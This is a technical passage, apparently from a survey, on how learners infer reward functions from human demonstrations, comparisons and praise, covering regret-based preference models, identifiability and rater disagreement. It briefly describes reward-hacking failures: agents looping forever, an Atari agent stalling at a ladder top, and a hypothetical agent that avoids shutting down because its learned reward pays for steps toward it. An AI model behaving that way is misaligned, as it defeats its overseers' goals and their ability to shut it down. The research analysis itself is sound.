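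The first feasible set always lies inside the second, because if J(π, r) equals J*(r), it is also at least J*(r) − t for any margin t of zero or more. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, point this out and also consider a demonstrator whose shortfall lies between a lower and an upper limit. If the lower limit is above zero, no reward function fits both this assumption and the assumption of optimality. For example, if the learner knows that the owner loses between 0.25 and 0.75 points per trip, the penalty must lie between 0.5 and 0.83 or between 1.5 and 2.5, which rules out 1, the answer under the assumption of optimality.

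The entropy assumption can be seen as a margin assumption that also specifies how the demonstrator's mistakes are distributed. If her policy π maximises J + λH, it does at least as well on that sum as an optimal policy would, so her return falls short of the best by at most λH(π). Her mistakes are also assumed to be random, and rarer when they lose more return.

That extra detail can also conflict with the data. If the owner went round on every trip, the optimal assumption gives p ≥ 1 and the margin of 0.75 gives p ≥ 0.625. But no finite penalty fits under the entropy assumption, because a person with an entropy bonus takes each available route some of the time.

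When the whole reward function is unknown, the entropy assumption rules out more than optimality does. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so the optimal assumption can never exclude it. With an entropy bonus, someone with zero reward would choose at random, and most people don't. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive exactly what remains:

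r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this leads to situation s′, and γ is the discount factor. The function v gives the value of being in each situation, and the learner can choose it freely. With 100 situations and 4 actions, the reward function has 400 numbers, but the policy provides only 300 independent constraints, so 100 numbers can still be chosen freely. The learner knows how attractive each action is compared with the alternatives, but not how much of that comes from immediate reward and how much from what happens afterwards. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same person under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, would determine the reward function up to a constant.

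### Where the entropy bonus and the margin come from

Ziebart and colleagues arrived at the entropy bonus by starting from averages in the demonstrations, such as how much time a person spends on the rug. Many policies match such averages, and they chose the one with the most entropy because this adds the fewest assumptions to the data. They proved that this choice minimises the worst-case error in predicting the person's actions, as measured by the logarithm of the predicted probabilities. This is a good reason to use the formula for prediction, but they did not present the bonus as a finding about human psychology. Treating the fitted reward as what the person wants requires a further assumption about how people err.

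Their helicopter experiment shows why the formula became popular anyway. They took a controller that was optimal for hovering in a simulator, added noise to its actions and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. They tried to recover the costs (negative rewards) behind the flights. A method that looked for costs under which the flights were optimal did badly, since no costs would make an optimal helicopter fly like that. The costs recovered with the entropy bonus produced a controller that did at least as well as the recorded flights under the true costs, and often better. The test suited the method, though, because the mistakes in the flights were random, as the method assumes.

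A margin allows for any pattern of mistakes, and it can make even a poor demonstrator useful. Suppose the owner is optimal and always goes round, so p ≥ 1. Her flatmate always crosses, and the learner knows that the flatmate loses at most 1 point by crossing, under the same reward function. Then 6 − 2p ≥ 3, so p must lie between 1 and 1.5. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that adding demonstrators like the flatmate to an optimal one can shrink the feasible set considerably. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead intersects the feasible sets of several people, each with a declared margin, and needs no optimal demonstrator.

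But someone has to specify the margins. If the true penalty is 2, the flatmate loses 2 points by crossing, and a learner using a margin of 1 has ruled out that value.

The size of the mistakes may also change while the learner watches. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study demonstrators who are still finding out what works in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. In one version, the demonstrator's average regret shrinks towards zero, and in another, its behaviour approaches a Boltzmann-rational policy. They prove guarantees for several learning algorithms and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

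### A walk past a doughnut shop

Many human mistakes are biased in a particular direction, rather than random or limited to a known size. A learner that treats these mistakes as noise can infer the opposite of what someone prefers.

A woman is walking to a café. One step before the café, she passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A doughnut is worth 6 points to her at once and −8 a step later, when she regrets it. The café is worth 1. The doughnut is worth −2 in total, so she would be 3 points better off at the café.

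She goes in because she discounts the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. Under this rule a reward loses half its weight if it moves from now to the next step, but only a sixth if it moves from four steps away to five. From three steps before the shop, the doughnut is worth 6/4 − 8/5 = −0.1 to her and the café is worth 1/5 = 0.2. The comparison changes as she walks:

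| Steps to the shop | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose a learner sees the walk but not the numbers. If it assumes she is optimal, it infers that she likes doughnuts at least as much as the café, because the café was only a step further on and she chose the doughnut.

A second learner assumes that she set out for the café and discounts hyperbolically. Let the doughnut be worth x at once and y a step later, and let the café be worth c. She preferred the café from three steps away, so c/5 > x/4 + y/5. She preferred the doughnut at the door, so x + y/2 > c/2. Together these give

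1.25x + y < c < 2x + y.

Both inequalities can hold only if x is positive, in which case c is greater than x + y, the doughnut's total value. The second learner therefore infers that she prefers the café. An assistant built on the first inference would order doughnuts for her, while one built on the second might suggest that she take a different street.

But the second learner relied on something the walk doesn't show. The way to the café is also the way to the shop, so a woman who wanted a doughnut all along would have taken the same steps.

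### Modelling false beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example in which the steps are more informative. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest path to the café but turns off into the second doughnut branch, although the first was closer to where she started. This route is poor whichever she prefers, because if she wanted a doughnut she should have gone to the first branch, and if she wanted the café she should have kept walking.

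One explanation is that Alice is what economists call naive, meaning that she discounts hyperbolically but expects her future self to keep to her present plan. Beth also discounts hyperbolically but is sophisticated, meaning that she predicts her own lapses, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. In the street example, if a back street reached the café in six steps, a sophisticated walker would compare 1/7 for the café with −0.1 for the doughnut she would otherwise end up eating, and would take the back street. A learner that assumes optimality would interpret the detour as a mistake or a fondness for walking.

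Evans and colleagues express both types in one formula for the value of taking action a in situation s at a delay of d steps from now:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the person's undiscounted reward, k is the strength of the discounting, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The types differ only in how they predict a′. Naive people predict that they will choose it using a delay of d + 1, as they would now. Sophisticated people predict that they will use a delay of zero, because the next step will be the present by then.

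The model also allows for false beliefs. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it, her long route might be a failed attempt to get noodles, with the café as her second choice. The learner starts with a joint prior over the person's rewards, beliefs, type, discounting and randomness, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to combinations that make the observed route more likely.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements in three experiments, because no one knows the true preferences of an imaginary walker. In the first, 120 people saw two trips suggesting that the walker liked the café, followed by either Alice's or Beth's route. They rated highest the explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.

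In the second, people saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. Some thought that Alice didn't know about the nearer branch, or preferred the second one. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same in the model's results and people's answers, and in both, temptation was less likely than a false belief or a simple preference. Temptation explains these routes only if the rewards fall in a narrow range, as they did for c above.

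The third experiment came closest to testing the inferred reward. Its 50 participants saw one walker make three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café by the longer route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. A model that didn't allow for time inconsistency in the walker inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

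That 0.59 is close to 54% is only weak evidence for the model. In a group of 50, 54% is 27 people against 23, which could easily happen if everyone were guessing. The result is better evidence against the rule that people value most what they choose most often, since about half of the participants didn't follow it. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model's inferences about walkers match people's. Evans and colleagues call finding another standard a priority.

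Different data may help more than a better model of the same data. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies people who first choose a menu and then, under temptation, choose something from it. Choosing a street is like choosing a menu because it determines whether a doughnut will be within reach. Milli proves that a learner that ignores temptation and models such people as rational cannot recover what they preferred before they were tempted. If people are sophisticated, meaning that they foresee their own lapses, the learner can ask which of two menus they would rather face. For n items, a number of questions roughly proportional to n² log n is enough to recover their preferences over menus, and n log n is enough for an approximate answer. The learner still has to assume this foresight, because a naive person would see no reason to avoid a menu with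 a doughnut on it.

### Drivers who do not notice the ice

A person may also act on an incomplete picture of the situation. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulate drivers who attend to only some of the objects on a road and then plan perfectly as if nothing else were there. Noticing each object takes a little mental effort, so a driver tends to notice the ones that matter for the plan. Habit also affects what a driver notices; for example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may be slow to notice ice.

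Their simplest road is a grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Driving onto ice loses no points by itself, but with probability 0.4 the car slides to one side, possibly into a cone or parked car.

Banerjee and colleagues recorded 100 trips by a driver who habitually ignored ice and gave them to a standard inverse reinforcement learning method. The method already had the true rewards for the goal, cones and cars, and it could explain the driving by adding a reward for visiting ice between cones and adjusting the driver's randomness and discounting. The best fit was still poor. The real driver used two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver used the first and mostly avoided the second. The fitted driver also drove more erratically and sometimes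 failed to reach the goal. A reward for ice can make a driver who knows that ice is slippery seek it out, but that driver still plans for the slide.

They had looked for a road on which the standard method would fail, so the result doesn't show how often it fails elsewhere. The poor fit was useful because it was a sign that something was wrong with the assumption. With a separate reward for every situation and action, the method could have matched the driving more closely, since every policy is optimal for some reward function. The mistake would then have been harder to see, and the learned reward would have attributed strange preferences to the driver.

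Inferring the habits directly worked better. For 1,000 simulated drivers, the researchers recovered how strongly each tended to notice or ignore ice and cones. The results were less accurate for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers watched for them regardless of their habits. In ten scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, the researchers recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each.

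These successes depended on knowing the rewards. Banerjee and colleagues assumed the reward function and inferred part of the planner, the reverse of standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function from an assumed planner. They also gave the method a list of possible habits, and the simulated drivers followed the model. They have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

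### Demonstrations meant to teach

The demonstrators discussed so far pursue their own goals as if nobody were watching, but someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may behave differently. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues model the person and the robot as players in a game with a shared reward function that only the person knows. They prove that the person's best strategy is not to act as they would alone, and that good play can include deliberate teaching.

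In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person, who just wants to get somewhere, is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement. A pedagogic person always walks on the grass, to teach the robot that it's allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

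Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed and sees the person use the pavement. If it assumes a literal person, the probability that the grass is allowed falls to (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1), or one third. If it assumes a pedagogic person, the probability falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher therefore makes the robot certain that the grass is forbidden when there is a one-in-three chance that it is allowed, while the opposite mistake only makes its conclusion too cautious.

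Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let U be the payoff that person and robot share:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot)
≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot)
≥ U(literal person, literal robot)
≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

Here a literal robot assumes a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes a teacher. The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot responds as well as possible to a teacher. The second holds because the teacher adapts to the literal robot and so does at least as well with it as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal person. A pedagogic robot paired with a literal person therefore never does better than a literal robot paired with a teacher.

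By this ranking, the literal robot is therefore the better choice for a designer who wants the best worst-case performance. The ranking doesn't show which robot will do better on average. If most people teach, the pedagogic robot may gain more from them than it loses with everyone else.

Milli and Dragan studied real people's demonstrations, using data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Sixty online participants moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, participants earned two cents for each point they scored. In the other condition, they also earned the points of a learner who would watch their demonstration. These participants often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles.

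As the theory predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, even though the pedagogic robot was built for them. This difference was not statistically significant. In simulations with ideal teachers, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one.

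One reason is that not everyone who was asked to teach taught as the model describes. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. An accuracy of 90% would still have beaten the literal robot, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

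A model that better predicts how teachers behave does not always help a robot infer their rewards. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted the demonstrations much better than either alone, but the robot inferred the rewards no more accurately. They also constructed a small example in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse for inferring the reward. The example depends on the learner giving two rewards equal prior odds, although one of them accounts for six of the nine demonstrations. With the correct prior, the more predictive model would also be better for inferring the reward. The general point still holds, because a model can predict well by capturing habits that everyone shares, such as walking in straight lines, and still misjudge the few choices that distinguish one reward from another.

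## Comparisons and praise read as judgements of reward gained or of progress made

People can often judge behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. Most can say which of two attempts by a simulated robot looks more like a backflip, even though few could control its joints well enough to perform one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of such judgements. They showed people pairs of video clips, each clip one or two seconds long, and asked which was better.

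The data are labels of the form "segment A is better than segment B", which don't show why the person preferred A. The agent may have collected more reward in A, made better decisions, or ended up in a more promising position. Each explanation implies a different assumption about how the labels relate to the true reward.

### Reward collected during a segment

Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, usually called Bradley–Terry. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one will beat the other. If S is the sum of a segment's rewards under r*, the probability depends only on the gap between the two sums:

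P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S_A − S_B)))

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters still make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other. They didn't discount rewards within a clip, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when in the clip something happens.

The summed-reward model suits complete trajectories, because everything the person cares about has happened by the end, but a segment stops partway. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The model predicts a preference for the first clip, which contains no damage, but most people would presumably prefer the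 second.

### How well the agent acted

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how much the agent lost by not acting optimally. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return from situation s onwards, and Q*(s, a) the highest expected return after taking action a there. Then

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

with one term for each action in the segment. If every action has a predictable result, the intermediate values cancel:

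regret = V*(start) − (S + V*(end))

The probability of preferring A has the same form as before, with regret_B − regret_A in place of S_A − S_B. The two models agree if both segments start in the same place, run until the task ends, and involve no randomness.

Suppose a robot is six steps from a goal and every step costs 1 point. In segment A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in segment B it takes two steps away. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer A with probability 0.5. The regret model compares each segment with the best possible return from the start, V*(start) = −6. After A the robot is four steps away, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. After B it is eight steps away, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98.

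Suppose people do prefer A 98% of the time, and a learner has to infer the reward function from their labels. If it assumes the labels reflect regret, a reward of −1 point per step explains them. If it assumes they reflect summed reward, the two sums must differ by 4, so a step towards the goal must earn 2 points more than a step away. Under this second assumption, the learner concludes that people value progress for its own sake, although the true reward subtracts the same amount for every step.

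These labels determine only that a step forward earns 2 points more than a step back. The rewards could be 0 and −2, and then the robot walks straight to the goal. But they could also be 1.5 and −0.5, so that one step each way earns 1 point in total, and a robot that maximises this reward will pace back and forth forever without reaching the goal.

### How people actually compare segments

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and paid 1 or 2 for each move, depending on the road surface. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. Participants practised driving, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 labels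 from 50 people.

Average loss measures how well each model predicted the labels. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label the person chose. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the chosen label. The regret model predicts better, but it leaves a lot unexplained, some of which may be noise that no model could predict.

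A second, more direct test used pairs of segments with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3, which summed reward can't explain.

With batches of roughly 18 to 90 labels, reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more labels, both models always succeeded. Knox and colleagues had collected a second round of comparisons specifically to improve the summed-reward model's results. Without that round, the summed-reward model produced driving worse than random moves.

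One weakness of the regret model is that it assumes people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to find, so their participants would sometimes have violated this assumption. But the researchers had also taught participants the rules and the exact rewards, which a rater in a less familiar task wouldn't know. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise between the two models that requires less knowledge of how the environment works.

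Researchers have only partly adopted the regret model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses regret to generate artificial labels because labels generated from summed reward don't match human judgements, but *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still follows the summed-reward version of Bradley–Terry as the standard framework.

### What unlimited labels would reveal

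Knox and colleagues also asked what a learner could infer if people followed the assumed model and the learner had infinitely many labels covering every pair of segments of a given length. They call a model identifiable if the learner is then certain to find a reward function with the same optimal policies as r*.

The regret model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so every optimal action appears in at least one of the segments that people rank highest. The proof assumes only that people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, so it doesn't depend on the exact Bradley–Terry formula.

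The summed-reward model can fail. For example, a safe action might earn 0 points while a risky one has even odds of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The risk is worth taking if the prize is above 10. But someone who always prefers the higher sum will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the learner can't infer from their labels whether to gamble.

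In principle, mistakes would help determine the size of the prize, because people who follow the Bradley–Terry formula make fewer of them when the gap between the options is larger. They would prefer playing safe to winning about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize were 9, and once in 59,900 if it were 11. Few datasets are large enough to show that difference.

Mistakes in the labels don't help identify a constant added to every reward. When two segments have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect which one is preferred. Yet adding 2 to every reward, which changes the reward for each step from −1 to +1, would make a robot avoid the goal instead of seeking it. The pacing robot had the same problem.

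Language-model training often uses segments of length one, a single reply to a prompt. In that case, the summed-reward model can't recover the discount factor either.

### When mistaking regret for reward does no harm

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why learners that assume people judge by summed reward could work as well as they have even if people judge by regret. From regret-based judgements, such a learner approximates the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the negative of a single action's regret. For the walking robot, the optimal advantage is 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back.

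Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward function is harmless. The best action in every situation earns 0 and anything worse earns less, so the highest possible total is 0, and only optimal behaviour reaches it. This reward can also speed up training, because the agent learns immediately whether an action was a mistake.

A learned approximation may be off by a constant or have other errors. The paper finds that whether these errors matter depends largely on loops, which are segments that end where they began. If the learned reward over some loop adds up to more than zero, an agent maximising that reward will repeat the loop for ever instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish as soon as it can, even in a task where it should keep going.

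Experiments in small grid worlds with simulated labels tested this by comparing an agent that used the learned function as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action in each situation. The two did equally well in 1,005 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the loops correctly predicted which would do better.

A partial remedy is to extend segments that finish early with steps worth 0 points. The added steps give the learner a fixed reference point and bring the best action's score closer to zero, but not all the way.

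The same paper reinterprets how developers fine-tune language models. Raters compare replies to a prompt, a learner assigns each reply a score, and the developers train the model to produce high-scoring replies. This treats each reply as a separate task and ignores the rest of the conversation. That is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because some replies, such as clarifying questions, are useful mainly for what follows them.

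If raters judge by regret, the score already takes the rest of the conversation into account, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The code is the same whether raters are assumed to judge by reward or by regret. The difference would matter if developers added up scores over a long conversation, because an arbitrary positive constant in each score would favour conversations that never end. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related argument that people judge an unfinished chain of reasoning steps by where it is likely to lead.

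### Separating goals from beliefs

Regret depends on what would have been best, and people can be wrong about that. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. The person prefers a clip in which the robot heads for the left edge of a grid, because they wrongly believe it can leave on the left and reappear on the right, next to the treasure. If a learner knows the true map, assumes the person knows it too, and interprets the preference as based on regret, it will infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge.

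They suggest scoring a segment by its bootstrapped return:

S + V(end)

V is the person's estimate of how much reward will follow, and it may be wrong. The learner fits the reward function and V together. It can separate them because V depends only on where a segment ends, while rewards add up along the whole segment. If two segments end in the same place, V cancels and any preference between them must come from the rewards along the way. In the treasure example, V captures the false belief about the left edge, so the belief doesn't affect the reward function.

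Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two conditions. Some reward function must represent the person's preferences over endless futures, and the person must judge each segment by imagining how it would continue, using the same picture of the world and the robot's behaviour each time. That picture may be false. They then work out which learners recover a reward function that ranks policies correctly, given unlimited labels and an accurate map:

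| How the person chooses | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By summed reward | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the alternatives in every row, but it needs a lot of data. In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two simulated people had the same goal, but only one believed that the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, and needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Collecting that many comparisons would take more than 300 people at the delivery experiment's rate of 40 to 50 per person. Comparing segments that end in the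 same place speeds up learning. The simulated people followed the bootstrapped model exactly, which real people may not.

### Means mistaken for ends

Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, in which case an assistant should cook more of them. Or they may dislike vegetables and eat them for their health, in which case the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use this example to distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want as a means to something else. They show that confusing the two even slightly can be disastrous.

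In the main example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state that earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point every step. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which earns M points and sends it back to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal 1 point instead of −1. Going round then earns 101 points in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

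Marklund and colleagues generalise this with a learned reward function that mixes the true reward with the value of each state:

r̂ = (1 − β) · r* + β · V*

Rescaling r̂ or adding a constant to it makes no difference. They prove that for any β above zero, the agent ends up with −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Ordinary reward learning can produce this mixture when people judge by bootstrapped return with correct values but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. If the learner compares single steps from the same situation, it learns V* itself, up to a constant. In the example with ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01.

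This is compatible with the finding that mistaking the optimal advantage for reward is harmless. The results differ because the learned reward functions take different forms, even though regret and bootstrapped return with correct values predict the same labels when segments start in the same state and nothing is random. The optimal advantage scores actions, so lingering at an instrumental goal gets a low score because it is a bad action. V* scores the agent's state instead, so an agent that stops just short of the goal keeps collecting a high score. A designer who makes rewards depend only on the agent's state therefore makes the dangerous outcome more likely, perhaps without noticing.

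Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures elsewhere when the agent can't often return to the highly rewarding states and can easily remain in promising but unrewarding ones. They proved their theorem only for the three-state example, but they point to agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to fetch a key, and completing the level ends the game. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

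Another hypothetical example is an agent whose owner wants it to shut down. If the learned reward gives points for steps towards shutting down, the agent gains points by staying on and repeating those steps.

### Changing the labels to fit the assumption

Researchers can try to get people to give preferences the way a chosen model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits how they already give them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They aimed to change how people turned rewards into labels without changing the rewards people had in mind.

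In the first experiment, some participants saw each segment's regret and others saw its summed reward. Both groups' labels moved significantly towards the model based on the quantity they saw, and learners inferred better reward functions from these labels in nearly every comparison. But calculating either quantity requires the true reward function, so this method can't be used where that function is unknown.

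The second experiment trained people to calculate either regret or summed reward, with ten people in each group. Both groups' labels again matched their model more closely. Labels from people trained on regret produced better reward functions than labels from untrained people, but labels from people trained on summed reward produced worse ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to the summed-reward model's identifiability problems. If so, data can fit an assumption better and still be less useful, because less can be learned from them under that assumption.

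When people trained on the delivery game then judged a different game with a spaceship, only the summed-reward training still had a significant effect on their labels. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Even so, the regret model fitted untrained participants' labels better than the summed-reward model fitted trained participants' labels, so untrained people seem to judge roughly by regret.

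The simplest intervention changed only the question, which was usually "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved labels slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on how well the labels fitted regret. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage a third model, similar to bootstrapped return, significantly moved labels towards regret instead.

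These studies are small, with nine or ten people per group after the first experiment. The statistical tests compared individual labels, and each person gave many, so the tests probably overstate how confidently the results apply to other people. Still, the wording of a question can affect the labels, so a dataset is hard to interpret without a record of what the raters were asked.

### A praise button

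Praise seems simpler than a comparison because it concerns one action at a time. Suppose the owner of the drinks robot has a button for praise and another for scolding, and the robot takes a seven-step detour round the rug. With a rug penalty of 2, the return is 2 for crossing the rug, 3 for the detour, and 4 for the six-step route round the rug. Should the owner praise the detour?

If praise is a reward, the robot should try to collect as much of it as possible. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) report in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this often leads an agent to keep repeating whatever earned praise without finishing the task.

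TAMER, an earlier learning method, avoids this by treating praise as a judgement of an action's long-run value. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that TAMER measures this value against a fixed ideal policy. The detour should therefore get the same response no matter how the robot usually behaves.

MacGlashan and colleagues instead treat praise as the advantage of an action over the agent's current policy π:

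A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

If the robot usually crosses the rug, the detour is 1 point better and deserves praise. If it usually takes the six-step way round, the detour is 1 point worse and deserves a scolding.

In an experiment to test whether people respond this way, online participants were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds it walked straight across the green squares, took a clumsy detour, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the clumsy detour, and participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50.

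The average rating for the first step of the third round was 9.8 if the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been good. People therefore praised the dog for this step in the first case and scolded it for the same step in the other two, so they were not giving each action a fixed response.

The numbers don't fit the advantage formula perfectly, though. A dog that repeats its usual detour hasn't changed its behavior, so its advantage should be about zero, not −18.3. Perhaps the participants had expected the dog to improve after two rounds of training. The experiment is better evidence that praise depends on the learner's skill than that praise equals the advantage.

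COACH uses praise to adjust the agent's policy directly. One of its authors used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget them. The trainer once taught the TAMER robot to stay still near a ball by praising it many times in quick succession. When it later stayed still correctly and got a single, weaker reward, it started moving. The weaker reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still, whereas under COACH any praise makes the action more likely.

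COACH learns a policy and never estimates r*. To infer the reward function from the same feedback, a learner would need to know how the agent was behaving, or how the trainer thought it was behaving, when the trainer gave each rating. If a trainer scolded a dog for a detour because it usually took a better route, a learner with only a list of actions and ratings could wrongly infer that the trainer dislikes detours in general.

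## Comparisons made by people who differ or who see only part

The preference models above describe one person who has watched the whole segment. Developers of language models usually collect labels from many people and fit a single reward function to all of them, as if one fully informed person had done the labelling. But people want different things, and they often see only part of what an AI system did. Either problem can make the learned reward function rank behaviour wrongly, however many labels there are.

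### Many raters, one reward function

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't among the learner's inputs. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, and random errors in the rater's judgement.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B by 1 unit, and the other 40% prefer B by 10 units. On average, raters prefer B by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. But if every rater picks the reply they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A learner using the Bradley–Terry model then scores A ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B, because it treats the disagreement between the two groups as noise in the choices of one person who slightly prefers A.

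Mistakes by the raters would help the learner rank A and B correctly. If the raters erred as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, people with the mild preference would pick A only 73% of the time, while the others would almost always pick B. A would win 44% of the comparisons, and the learner would correctly put B ahead, but the gap of 0.25 would still be much too small.

A better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, even with error-free labels. If the 60% preferred A by 10 units and the 40% preferred B by 1, the average would favour A by 5.6 units, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that deterministically turns such labels into scores must sometimes rank options differently from the average. The average also assumes that one rater's unit is worth the same as another's, and the labels provide no way to test this.

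### Why the scores follow a voting rule

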